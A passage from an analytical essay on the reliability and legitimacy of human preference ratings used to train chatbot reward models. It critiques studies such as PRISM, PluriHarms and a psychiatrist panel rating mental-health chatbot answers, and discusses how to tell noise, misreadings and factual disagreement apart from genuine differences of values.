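| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stood out | The score changes with the wording | Ask more carefully |
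| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as an unread answer | The score makes no sense for the item | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude | The score survives repetition and rewording | Train on it |

They acknowledge an important gap in these tests. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even though her ratings measure something the developer didn't ask about.

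People who do have values can also fail the tests, such as the doctor torn between catching haemorrhages and sparing patients needless fear. A developer who followed the table strictly would class her changing scores as non-attitudes and discard them, losing the evidence that both concerns matter to her. Ghafouri and colleagues avoid this by calling such cases constructed preferences, but they base that label on what the item is about, since the retest gives the same result for constructed preferences and non-attitudes.

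### The 44 repeated ratings in PRISM

Their main evidence on repeated ratings comes from PRISM, a dataset collected from 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants talked to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

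Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had given the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The gaps were as large as 90 points. They classed 25 of these cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

One participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and probably hadn't read it when she gave the 47.

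The 57% is a share of the cases that had already failed the retest, not of all ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that they can't estimate a base rate from those cases. Finding 44 pairs that differed by 15 points would mean that PRISM participants were very consistent if they had scored thousands of identical replies twice, but very inconsistent if they had scored only 60.

The paper also gives a broader figure, but it measures something different because it includes pairs with different replies. In about 20% of the similar pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues first identified in PRISM, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. Of these 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. People should score different replies to the same prompt differently if one is better. An appendix repeats the count at the same similarity threshold but reports 43,933 pairs instead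 of roughly 680, with 55% of them inconsistent instead of 20%. The rate also stays between 54% and 55% however similar the prompts have to be. Ghafouri and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but one would expect inconsistency to fall as the items became more alike. The rate would stay flat if the count matched prompts and ignored differences between replies, because it would then mostly reflect that people like some replies more than others.

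It is also unclear when participants gave the 44 pairs of scores. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as coming from different occasions, but some pairs may have been given at the same moment. In every turn of a PRISM conversation after the first, the participant saw two replies from the same model side by side and scored each, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. Several of the published examples clearly come from the middle of a conversation, including a reply to a participant's thanks for investment advice, which she scored 100 and 50. She may well have seen two identical replies at once and scored them differently because she thought she was supposed to choose between them. Even repeats from separate conversations probably fell within one sitting, as the whole task took 70 minutes on average. The 44 cases are therefore weak evidence of how ratings change from one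 day to the next.

The sorting into categories also calls for some caution. Since all 44 cases had failed the same test, the researchers had to sort them by content, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such a reply. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this split as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they had assigned the categories partly by content.

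Another explanation for the scores of 10, 50 and 100 is that nobody knows what a "Perfect" reply to "Hello" would be. The participant might have consistently thought the reply was fine but had no stable idea of where "fine" belongs on the slider. Either explanation makes the scores useless for training, but the difference matters for the question of whether people have preferences. A simple test would be to ask the participant to choose between the polite reply and a rude one.

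Some ratings surely reflect no underlying view, but these examples, though striking, are a poor guide to expert raters. The participants were crowdworkers, and only eight of the 44 cases involved factual questions. A doctor's scores for headache advice may be noisy, but she probably has some view of it.

### Changing the wording

To test sensitivity to wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100, without seeing any model's reply. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues picked seven pairs of similar prompts that up to 100 people had rated, and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. On those three pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart and 70.8% were within 15 points.

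The largest gap came from a participant who scored two requests for instructions on pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits, giving the first 100 and the second 0. The first mentions ignoring alarms, and the second mentions suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that she was responding to the surface wording.

That may be right, but the design can't show it because it had no exact repeats. If the same person had rated the first wording twice, she might also have given it 100 and then 0. The 16.7% therefore combines sensitivity to wording with ordinary noise. To separate them, a developer needs repeat ratings with identical wording and with new wording, and needs to compare the gaps between ratings in each case.

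Whether two requests are equivalent is also a matter of opinion, and one researcher decided it. Participants gave the first reactor request an average score of 79.6 and the second 64.7. Random noise tends to cancel out in averages, so they evidently shared a sense that the first was worse. The result also depends heavily on which pairs are included. One of the three pairs was about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, and nearly everyone scored both versions close to zero. Only 5% of participants gave scores more than 30 points apart on that pair, compared with 22% and 24% on the other two.

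### What filtering inconsistent raters removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters would change the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This would be a large practical effect, but it depends on a measure of inconsistency that doesn't use repeated ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues call the measure an inconsistency ratio. Language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the ratio divides the variance of her scores within the theme by the variance expected if the prompts she rated had been grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means that her scores vary as much within the theme as across random prompts, which they take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

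However, prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who notices the differences will have a higher inconsistency ratio than one who doesn't. Spread across different items counts as a sign of expertise in the CWS index, but some of the same spread raises the inconsistency ratio. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model of the ratio, differences between themes made up about half of the variance left after accounting for raters' backgrounds, and lasting differences between raters made up only 11%. One likely reason is that some themes contain a wider range of prompts than others.

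The ratio correlates at −0.65 with a rater's average harm score, so raters with high ratios tend to be more permissive. Raters with ratios below the median gave scores 13 points higher than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency pushes ratings in one direction. The limits of the scale could produce the same correlation without any inconsistency. In an invented example, two raters score equal numbers of harmless, borderline and dangerous prompts, and both would repeat every score exactly.

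| | Harmless | Borderline | Dangerous | Average | Variance across all prompts | Variance within a theme | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 5 | 95 | 100 | 67 | 1,906 | 6 | 0.003 |
| Lenient rater | 5 | 40 | 90 | 45 | 1,217 | 625 | 0.51 |

The theme in the example contains equal numbers of borderline and dangerous prompts. The strict rater's scores for them bunch together because she has no room above 100, while the lenient rater has room to score them differently. Dividing by each rater's overall variance is meant to correct for differences in scale use, but it doesn't remove this effect. Real inconsistency could also contribute to the correlation, because someone who clicks at random will average about 50, which is too low if most of the prompts are harmful. The published correlation can't show how much each explanation contributes.

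The changed verdicts have similar problems. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and recorded whether most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from raters with low ratios changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from raters with high ratios changed it on 11. A close verdict among five raters can change by chance, so drawing from a random half of the raters would be a useful comparison. Raters with low ratios are also stricter, so the filter changes the balance of opinion on the panel whether or not it reduces noise, which raises a question of fairness as well as measurement. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

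### Strong and slight preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on chatbots that remember facts about their users, describes a simpler and more convincing retest. Eighty-seven crowdworkers compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, using stored facts about the participant for only one. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

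The raters preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called the answer "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers decided that slight preferences were too unreliable and tested their reward model only on strong ones, which left 291 of the 821 usable judgments.

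It makes sense that people repeat strong preferences more often, and Keswani and colleagues found that people choosing between kidney patients also repeated their choices more often when the decision was not close. But the difference here is very uncertain, at 15 percentage points with a margin of error of about 22. That margin doesn't account for all the repeats coming from ten people.

Slight preferences are also more informative than they appear from the 58.6% figure. If every change was a reversal, a person followed her stable preference about 71% of the time when it was slight and 85% when it was strong. Some changes may have been milder, because participants could also answer that the two were about the same. A developer could average slight preferences over many similar pairs instead of discarding them.

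Discarding weak preferences also causes a problem when raters use the scale differently. Suppose Abara and Brandt have identical opinions, but Abara often writes "much better" and Brandt almost never does. If the developer keeps only strong preferences, Abara's ratings will dominate the training data because of her choice of words. The developer will also lose most of the pairs in which both answers are good.

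Self-agreement also gives a standard for judging reward models. The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, close to the 73.9% that people repeated, but it could probably still have been improved. Self-agreement is lower than the best possible accuracy because it compares two noisy choices, while a prediction has to match only one. A model that always predicted each participant's stable preference would match about 85% of their choices.

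People can also contradict themselves within minutes if the question changes form. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years. Each talked to four models side by side, scored the conversations from 0 to 100 and also ranked them. The highest-scoring model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The two methods therefore measure something in common, but in almost a third of trials a developer would have recorded a different favourite depending on the method.

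The same participants seemed much steadier about their general wishes. In the original study, each had described how an AI model should behave. Two years later, 92.0% agreed that their description still reflected what they wanted. The students' weights were likewise steadier than their ratings. But this was an easy test, because agreeing with one's own old statement is easier than writing the same thing again from scratch, and few people would disown a wish for factual answers. Nearly half of the participants edited their descriptions when given the chance, though most changes were small.

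### Nine experts and their business proposals

Retests of professionals are even harder to find. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents. Three worked in language-technology research and six in the IT industry. They scored the proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. About three months later, experts scored some of the proposals again. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25.0% fell by one point.

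Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores behind these percentages. The percentages would fit eight scores (three unchanged, three higher and two lower) or any multiple of eight. If there were only eight, the 95% confidence interval for the unchanged share would run from about 9% to 76%. The result suggests that expert scores can be unsteady, but it's far too uncertain to use as an estimate for other experts.

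Lin and colleagues interpret the changes as drift in the experts' standards, but noise explains them at least as well. The scores moved in both directions, and two ratings per proposal are too few to tell drift from noise.

The study mainly aimed to train a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce each expert's scores. The researchers tried instructions alone, a few scored examples, fine-tuning on the expert's scores, and "editing", which makes small targeted changes to the model's weights. The table shows how often the model's score exactly matched the expert's. The last two columns show the change in percentage points when editing used the expert's own account of her criteria in addition to her professional background, and then her reasoning about examples as well.

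| Expert | Instructions only | With examples | Fine-tuned | Edited, background only | Adding criteria | Adding criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% | −3.5 | −3.5 |
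| F | 15.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 15.0% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 31.7% | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% | −4.3 | −12.9 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that some experts are much harder to imitate than others. But the experts' own inconsistency limits how accurate a model can be. Suppose an expert gives her usual score half the time, and otherwise goes one point higher or lower with equal probability. She would repeat 37.5% of her scores, the same share as in the retest. A model that always predicted her usual score would match only half of the scores she gave. By that standard, the fine-tuned model's 45.9% for expert D is close to the limit. Its 22.8% for expert E could mean that E has unusual opinions or is unusually noisy. Separate retest results for D and E would help to decide which, but the published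 retest percentages pool the experts.

Noise can't explain all the failures. Across the experts, the edited models matched only 4.1% of the scores for innovativeness, against 36.4% for technical validity. Lin and colleagues suggest that innovativeness depends more on outside knowledge and values. But if the scale has ten points or fewer, a model could match at least 10% of an expert's scores by always giving that expert's most common score. An accuracy of 4.1% therefore suggests that the models consistently scored too high or too low, which is a level difference and may have nothing to do with values.

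Stated criteria improved the model's accuracy for one of the nine experts, made no difference for another and reduced it for seven. This fits the older finding that experts' stated weights often differ from the weights implied by their judgments. Lin and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that much of what experts know is hard to put into words. They also note that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so their answers may have been rationalisations.

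However, the result would look the same if the editing method had failed. The study used a single small model and a technique designed for correcting facts, and there is no particular reason to expect a paragraph about someone's criteria to help it. A more direct test would be to ask each expert for numerical weights for her criteria, use them to predict her scores on new proposals, and compare those predictions with those from a regression on her earlier scores.

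### Doctors, lawyers and programmers

There seems to be no published retest in which practising doctors, lawyers or programmers rate the same chatbot answers on two different days. HealthBench uses physicians but has no repeated judgments. The best available figures for professionals come from biopsies and software estimates, and the best for chatbot answers come from crowdworkers. Applying the professional figures to a panel of doctors rating chatbot answers assumes that the profession matters more than the task, and applying the crowdworker figures assumes the opposite.

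She could replace that assumption with a measurement at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and ideally in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Doctors charge far more per rating, but the proportion would be the same. They also suggest at least 15–20 repeats per rater. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but too few to measure one doctor's self-agreement with any precision.

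## When a stable difference is a difference of values

If Abara and Brandt give the same scores again a month later, their difference is stable, but it may have a cause other than values. Even if they do hold different values, it doesn't follow that both views deserve weight in training, because a doctor can sincerely hold a value that a medical chatbot shouldn't learn.

A stable difference between raters may come from a scoring fault rather than a difference of values. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), four AI systems and 15 counselling experts scored the same 18 simulated counselling sessions. When a system scored the sessions again, its scores were sometimes almost identical, with ICCs between runs ranging from 0.33 to 0.96. Yet all four systems rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by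 1.2 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale. A developer who saw such a stable gap would probably suspect a scoring fault before a different view of good counselling, and should be equally willing to suspect a fault when the consistent scorer is a doctor.

### Stable differences with other causes

At least six causes besides values could make Abara and Brandt differ in the same way every time.

| Cause | Example | What should close the gap |
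|---|---|---|
| Level | Brandt scores every answer a point lower | Comparing each score with the doctor's own average |
| A criterion read differently | Brandt takes "helpful" to mean "saves the user a trip" | Rewording the criterion |
| Different factual beliefs | Brandt thinks fewer of these headaches are dangerous | Giving both doctors the same figures |
| Different imagined users | Abara pictures a pensioner and Brandt a student | Adding the user's age and history to the prompt |
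| Missing knowledge | Brandt hasn't heard that a guideline has changed | Showing her the new guideline |
| A conflict of interest | Abara's clinic earns money from appointments | Asking doctors who have no such stake |

Differences in factual beliefs are especially easy to mistake for differences in values. Suppose two doctors, Abara and Brandt, each want an answer to recommend an appointment if the chance of a haemorrhage, multiplied by the harm of missing one, exceeds the harm of a needless appointment. Both think that missing a haemorrhage is as bad as 5,000 needless appointments, but Abara puts the chance of a haemorrhage at 1 in 2,000 and Brandt puts it at 1 in 20,000. For Abara, the expected harm of not recommending an appointment equals 2.5 needless appointments, so she wants the recommendation. For Brandt it equals 0.25, so she doesn't, even though her values are the same as Abara's.

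Now suppose both doctors put the chance at 1 in 8,000, but Abara thinks a missed haemorrhage is as bad as 20,000 needless appointments and Brandt thinks it is as bad as 2,000. The expected harms are again 2.5 and 0.25, so the doctors give the same ratings as before, but now their ratings differ because of their values. Policy capturing would produce the same weights in both cases. A captured weight on "advises seeing a doctor" therefore combines what a doctor believes with what she cares about, and more ratings of the same kind won't separate the two.

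HealthBench's physicians disagreed more often when prompts were unclear, but not when the uncertainty was purely medical, which is some evidence that they were imagining different users. Using a separate classification, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 35.3% of cases where the prompt gave too little context and on 25.8% where it gave enough. One would expect the opposite pattern if contested medical questions were the main source of disagreement. But the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so values and noise could both explain much of the rest.

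Conflicts of interest can be hard to tell from differences of values because raters may sincerely believe what also benefits them. A doctor whose clinic sells appointments may honestly believe in their value, give the same scores when asked again, and defend those scores well. Psychiatrists who rate mental health chatbots are judging a possible competitor, which may affect what they notice even if they try to be fair. The developer can ask raters to disclose such interests and check whether experts without them score differently.

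### Values behind unsteady ratings

A doctor's values can affect her choice even if she doesn't choose the same way every time. Suppose one answer explains home care and lists warning signs, and another only advises seeing a doctor. Under the equations from the policy-capturing example, Abara's predicted scores are 3.0 and 3.1, so a little noise can reverse her choice. Brandt's are 4.0 and 2.1, so she will nearly always choose the first. A developer who kept only the pairs on which both doctors chose consistently would discard this one, even though the doctors' different weights explain why Brandt is consistent and Abara is not.

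Near-ties can make experts very inconsistent, even about facts. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, the pathologists repeated their first verdict only 53% of the time.

A doctor torn between catching haemorrhages and sparing patients needless fear may rate inconsistently when those aims conflict, but will rate consistently when an answer does well or badly on both. A doctor with no opinion will be inconsistent in either case. To tell the two apart, the developer should include some answers that do well on both aims or badly on both.

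A rater's scores can also change because her values have changed. Suppose Abara gives less weight to appointments after months of seeing frightened patients with nothing wrong. If her values changed, her old and new scores both reflect what she valued at the time. But she may have changed her estimate of the risk instead, so the developer would need to ask her why she now scores differently.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

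In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) make a large part of the case that stable differences between real expert raters reflect different values. Four chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered invented messages from people with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales together, then independently scored all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The table shows the ICC for a single rater and each psychiatrist's average score.

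| Factor | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
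| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All of these ICCs are below 0.40, a common threshold for minimally acceptable reliability. The psychiatrists disagreed least about ADHD and most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, supporting suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or colluding with delusions.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. For A, the first question was whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help. C emphasised the user's culture and wanted the chatbot to be explicit about its limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects these outlooks "rather than measurement error".

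That conclusion is too strong. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, we don't know how consistently each would score the same answer again. On active listening, for example, the three psychiatrists' average scores are at most 0.4 points apart, so most of the disagreement is about particular answers, and much of it could be noise.

On boundaries, however, A's average is 1.69 points above C's. Noise that varies from answer to answer would almost cancel out over 360 answers, so the gap is stable, at least over the period in which they did the rating. It also accounts for most of the disagreement on this factor. If each psychiatrist had given their own average to every answer, their scores would have differed from the panel's mean by 0.69 points on average, compared with the actual figure of about 0.77.

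C gave a 2 to 332 of all 360 answers, or 92%. Among the 170 answers that A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 to 163, or 96%. The 96% adds less than it appears to, because we would expect about 157 of the 170 even if C's scores had nothing to do with A's.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries is −0.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as meaning that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. However, alpha also falls when some raters score consistently higher than others. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater's scores depended on the answers. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores had a weak tendency to rise and fall together.

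The paper also misreads its harm scales. The rubric in the appendix defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least harm, but the paper describes C as seeing the most and infers a single, demanding outlook that explains all of C's scores. C thought the answers were nearly harmless but lacked empathy and clear boundaries, which fits neither general strictness nor the outlook the paper describes. B, whom the paper calls engagement-centred, saw more harm than A, whom it calls safety-first. The interviews may still accurately describe what the psychiatrists care about, but the three labels do not predict the scores very well.

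C's own explanation is better evidence. C gave high marks for boundaries only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. This would explain why C gave nearly every answer a 2. Jafari and colleagues have released the data, so it would be easy to check whether the 28 answers to which C did not give a 2 are the ones with such a reminder.

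From the explanation, the raters seem to have disagreed at least partly because they read a criterion differently. The rubric reserves a 4 for answers with a "clear role statement" that also recommend professional care when needed. It gives a 2 to answers that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment. No level describes an answer that has no disclaimer but stays within its role and refers the user to a professional. C treated the missing disclaimer as decisive, while A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

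A and C may also differ in their values. C pointed out that a chatbot doesn't know how isolated users are or whom else they might consult, and may think it therefore has a duty to state its limits. The researchers could test this by splitting the criterion into two questions: does the answer say that it comes from an AI, and how much does that matter? If A and C agreed on the first question but still differed on the second, misreading would no longer explain the gap, although different beliefs about whether disclaimers protect users still might.

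The disagreement over suicide is even harder to interpret. The psychiatrists' scores differed from the panel's mean by 0.60 points on average for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between the two figures is small, and it looks more significant than it is because the categories were chosen from nearly opposite ends of a list of ten. Values could explain the disagreement if the psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk. Different factual beliefs could also explain it, since Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Hard cases should also produce more noise. B offered another explanation, telling the interviewer, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

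### Tests that separate the causes

The psychiatrists' ratings don't rule out these explanations because every rater saw each answer once, under one set of instructions. A more informative study would change one possible cause at a time and check whether the difference in ratings disappeared.

Classifying contested items by their likely cause takes less work. Zhang and colleagues sorted contested pairs of chatbot answers into ten categories, and a pair could belong to several. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the contested pairs from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2. Unclear tasks contributed to 20% and 22% respectively, and errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. The other categories cover format, aesthetic taste, technical level and four kinds of disagreement about refusals.

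These categories describe the answers better than they describe the raters' reasons. Two raters may disagree about length because one likes detail, or because one imagines a reader in a hurry. They may disagree about an answer containing a mistake because only one noticed it, or because both did and only one thought it mattered. The researchers also agreed only moderately when they labeled the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

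Other taxonomies have a similar limit. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of legal case classification, combines earlier lists of sources of disagreement, which include personal opinion, ambiguous text, annotators' mistakes, imprecise instructions and changes in a person's mental state over time. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources into the data, the task and the annotator, and separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind. This distinction is useful for modelling, but it doesn't separate values from consistent misreadings, since a model can learn Brandt's misreading of "helpful" as easily as her values.

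If Brandt thinks that "helpful" means "saves the user a trip", the developer can replace the word with "helps the user decide what to do next" and have both doctors score the answers again. They should also rescore some answers under the old wording, so that the developer can allow for noise. Asking the doctors whether they understand the criterion in the same way isn't enough. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced agreement between raters from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters confirmed that the task was the same. In the paper's own study, ten freelance raters using paraphrased instructions reached an average kappa of 0.71. It doesn't report a matching figure for people using identical instructions, so it can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from the wording.

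**Supplying facts.** In the haemorrhage example, the developer could show both doctors a good study that puts the chance at 1 in 8,000. If they differed only in their estimates, Abara would stop wanting the appointment, because both doctors would now put the expected harm of skipping it at 0.625 of the harm of a needless appointment. If they differed in how bad they think a missed haemorrhage is, the figure would change neither doctor's answer. Real doctors won't always accept the figure, and may reasonably doubt that the study's patients resemble chatbot users. The developer should therefore ask for their estimates before and after they see the evidence.

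In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) did something similar with medical errors in chatbot answers. Medical experts judged a passage alone, then read comments from earlier reviewers and from GPT-5 and could revise their judgment. Some who had initially seen no error now reported one, and they reported major errors about as often as minor ones. In 12% of the initial judgments, the experts had said they needed to do more research first. Missing knowledge and simple oversight can therefore cause disagreement even among people with medical training.

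Even with the comments, experts disagreed on 22 of the 114 passages that two of them judged, with one finding an error and the other not. These passages are not typical, because Cecil and Freedman mostly selected ones that had already divided reviewers. They acknowledge that their method can't separate slips from real disagreement, and warn that a persuasive but incorrect comment could sway an expert. A developer could measure this risk by planting a few plausible but false comments. If the experts accept those as readily as the true ones, they are deferring to the comments more than learning from them.

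For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and gave their reasons. They later reviewed everyone's reasons with the names removed. Chew and colleagues later reanalysed this dataset.

The raters stood by 88.6% of their own reasons, and at least two of the other three raters accepted 82.8%. Agreement between the raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that raters no longer supported themselves, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that the other raters accepted. The rise to 0.50 is more informative, because removing labels that other raters reject will increase measured agreement in almost any group. It suggests that some of the disagreement came from labels that raters were willing to withdraw. After those labels were removed, there were still 1.5 different labels per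 case on average, compared with about 1.8 before.

This test suits expert raters well because they give their reasons along with their ratings, not in an interview weeks later. It has two weaknesses. The raters saw everyone's reasons while reviewing their own, so they may have been responding to colleagues as well as reflecting. Some people are also far quicker to disown their work than others, as Chew and colleagues found. They also found that people were more likely to stand by their labels on ambiguous cases, even when others disagreed. That may be because each reading was defensible, or because ambiguity makes any label easier to defend.

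Consistent reasons don't have to come from values, either. Chew and colleagues warn that people can form stable camps because they learned from the same guidelines, or because one camp has more expertise than the other. If the cardiologists on a panel always disagree with the family doctors about chest pain, the cardiologists may have different values, or they may know more about heart disease.

Two doctors who discuss their scores can discover that they imagined different users, read a criterion differently or relied on different evidence. If they agree on all of that and still score the answers differently, the most likely explanation is that they have different values.

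Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion could settle disagreements like those between their psychiatrists. They argue that prolonged discussion might make experts conform to the group, so the ratings would no longer measure independent professional judgment. Agreement would also require someone to abandon a clinical philosophy, and there may be no correct answer to agree on. Longer training may not help much either. Kiuchi and colleagues cite studies in which raters of counselling sessions reached only fair agreement on some scales after about 40 hours of training.

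The objection about conformity is serious. A junior doctor may give way to a senior one, or a minority may tire of explaining itself, and a value difference will then look like a misunderstanding that has been cleared up. The other two objections are weaker. A discussion could help to find out whether the psychiatrists differ in philosophy or in how they read the rubric, and they could have one without having to agree on a score.

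A developer can reduce the pressure to conform by having doctors read each other's reasons with the names removed, discuss them without having to agree, and then rate the answers again in private. The developer can also check whether a change of mind is real. If discussion persuaded Brandt that warning signs matter more than she had thought, she should give them more weight when she rates answers the group never discussed, and still do so a month later. If she was only being polite, she will probably go back to scoring as she did before.

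*Judgment Sieve* (2023), which tests different remedies for ambiguity and for disagreement, notes that it can be important to train participants to argue well and to keep discussions collaborative and inclusive. In Brehmer's experiments, participants' judgments became less consistent while their policies were converging. A gap that remains right after a discussion may therefore be new noise, which is another reason to repeat the ratings later.

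A disagreement that disappears in discussion is only moderate evidence of a misunderstanding, because people can concede for bad reasons. A disagreement that persists through a careful discussion and a later private rating is much stronger evidence of a value difference.

### What makes a value difference legitimate

Even if Abara and Brandt hold different values, it doesn't follow that both views should influence the chatbot. Here, a rater's view is legitimate if the developer has good reason to let it influence the model rather than correct or exclude it. A legitimate view can still be wrong or unpopular, and its legitimacy doesn't determine how much weight it should get.

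Jafari and colleagues suggest one standard when they describe A's and C's positions on boundaries as "defensible within psychiatric practice". On this account, a view is legitimate if a competent member of the profession could hold it. Another possible account counts a view as legitimate if the rater still endorses her reasons on reflection, which is roughly what Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested. A more demanding one also requires the view to survive shared facts and discussion with people who disagree. The accounts give different verdicts on these invented doctors:

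| Doctor | Within professional standards | Endorsed on reflection | Survives facts and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks down answers with exclamation marks, and disowns the habit when she notices it | Yes | No | No |
| Relies on an outdated guideline, and is sure that she is right until she sees the new one | No | Yes | No |
| Thinks that smokers deserve less help, and knows all the arguments against this | No | Yes | Yes |
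| Has a reasonable view, but gives way to a senior colleague | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the three, only professional standards exclude the doctor who thinks smokers deserve less help. But they give little guidance on new questions. Jafari and colleagues point out that existing guidelines for mental health care address clinicians who look after a patient over time, not people scoring a single chatbot answer. Standards can also protect a profession's habits or income, and they would have excluded some doctors who were right before their colleagues were.

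Asking whether an expert endorses a judgment on reflection respects that expert but rules out very little, because people readily endorse their own mistakes. In the VariErr data, 153 reasons for the label "neutral" failed the rater's own review or the other raters' review. In 92 of those cases, the other raters rejected the reason but the rater who wrote it still thought it made sense.

Requiring a difference to survive facts and discussion is the best safeguard against factual error, but it makes legitimacy depend on how well the discussion goes. The doctor who deferred to her senior colleague gave up a reasonable view because of her rank. Counting her later private rating instead of what she conceded in the discussion would correct the verdict in the last row.

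A developer could combine the accounts by giving the doctors the same facts, letting them discuss their reasons, and treating any differences that remain when they answer privately as differences of values. Professional standards would then set limits where they clearly apply, as they do to the doctor who would help smokers less. Abara's and Brandt's views would probably both count as legitimate if they came from values and not from different estimates of the risk.

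The argument still has a gap, because the doctors' training gives them more authority on some matters than on others. They know more than most people about how often a headache signals a haemorrhage. It's less obvious that they should decide how many needless appointments are justified to prevent one missed case, since patients bear both the fear and the risk. Jafari and colleagues make a related point about mental health, where patients, carers and peer supporters may judge a chatbot's answers differently from psychiatrists. So even if an all-doctor panel shows that doctors hold two legitimate views, it can't rule out other views that deserve a hearing.

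## Reward models that keep raters apart

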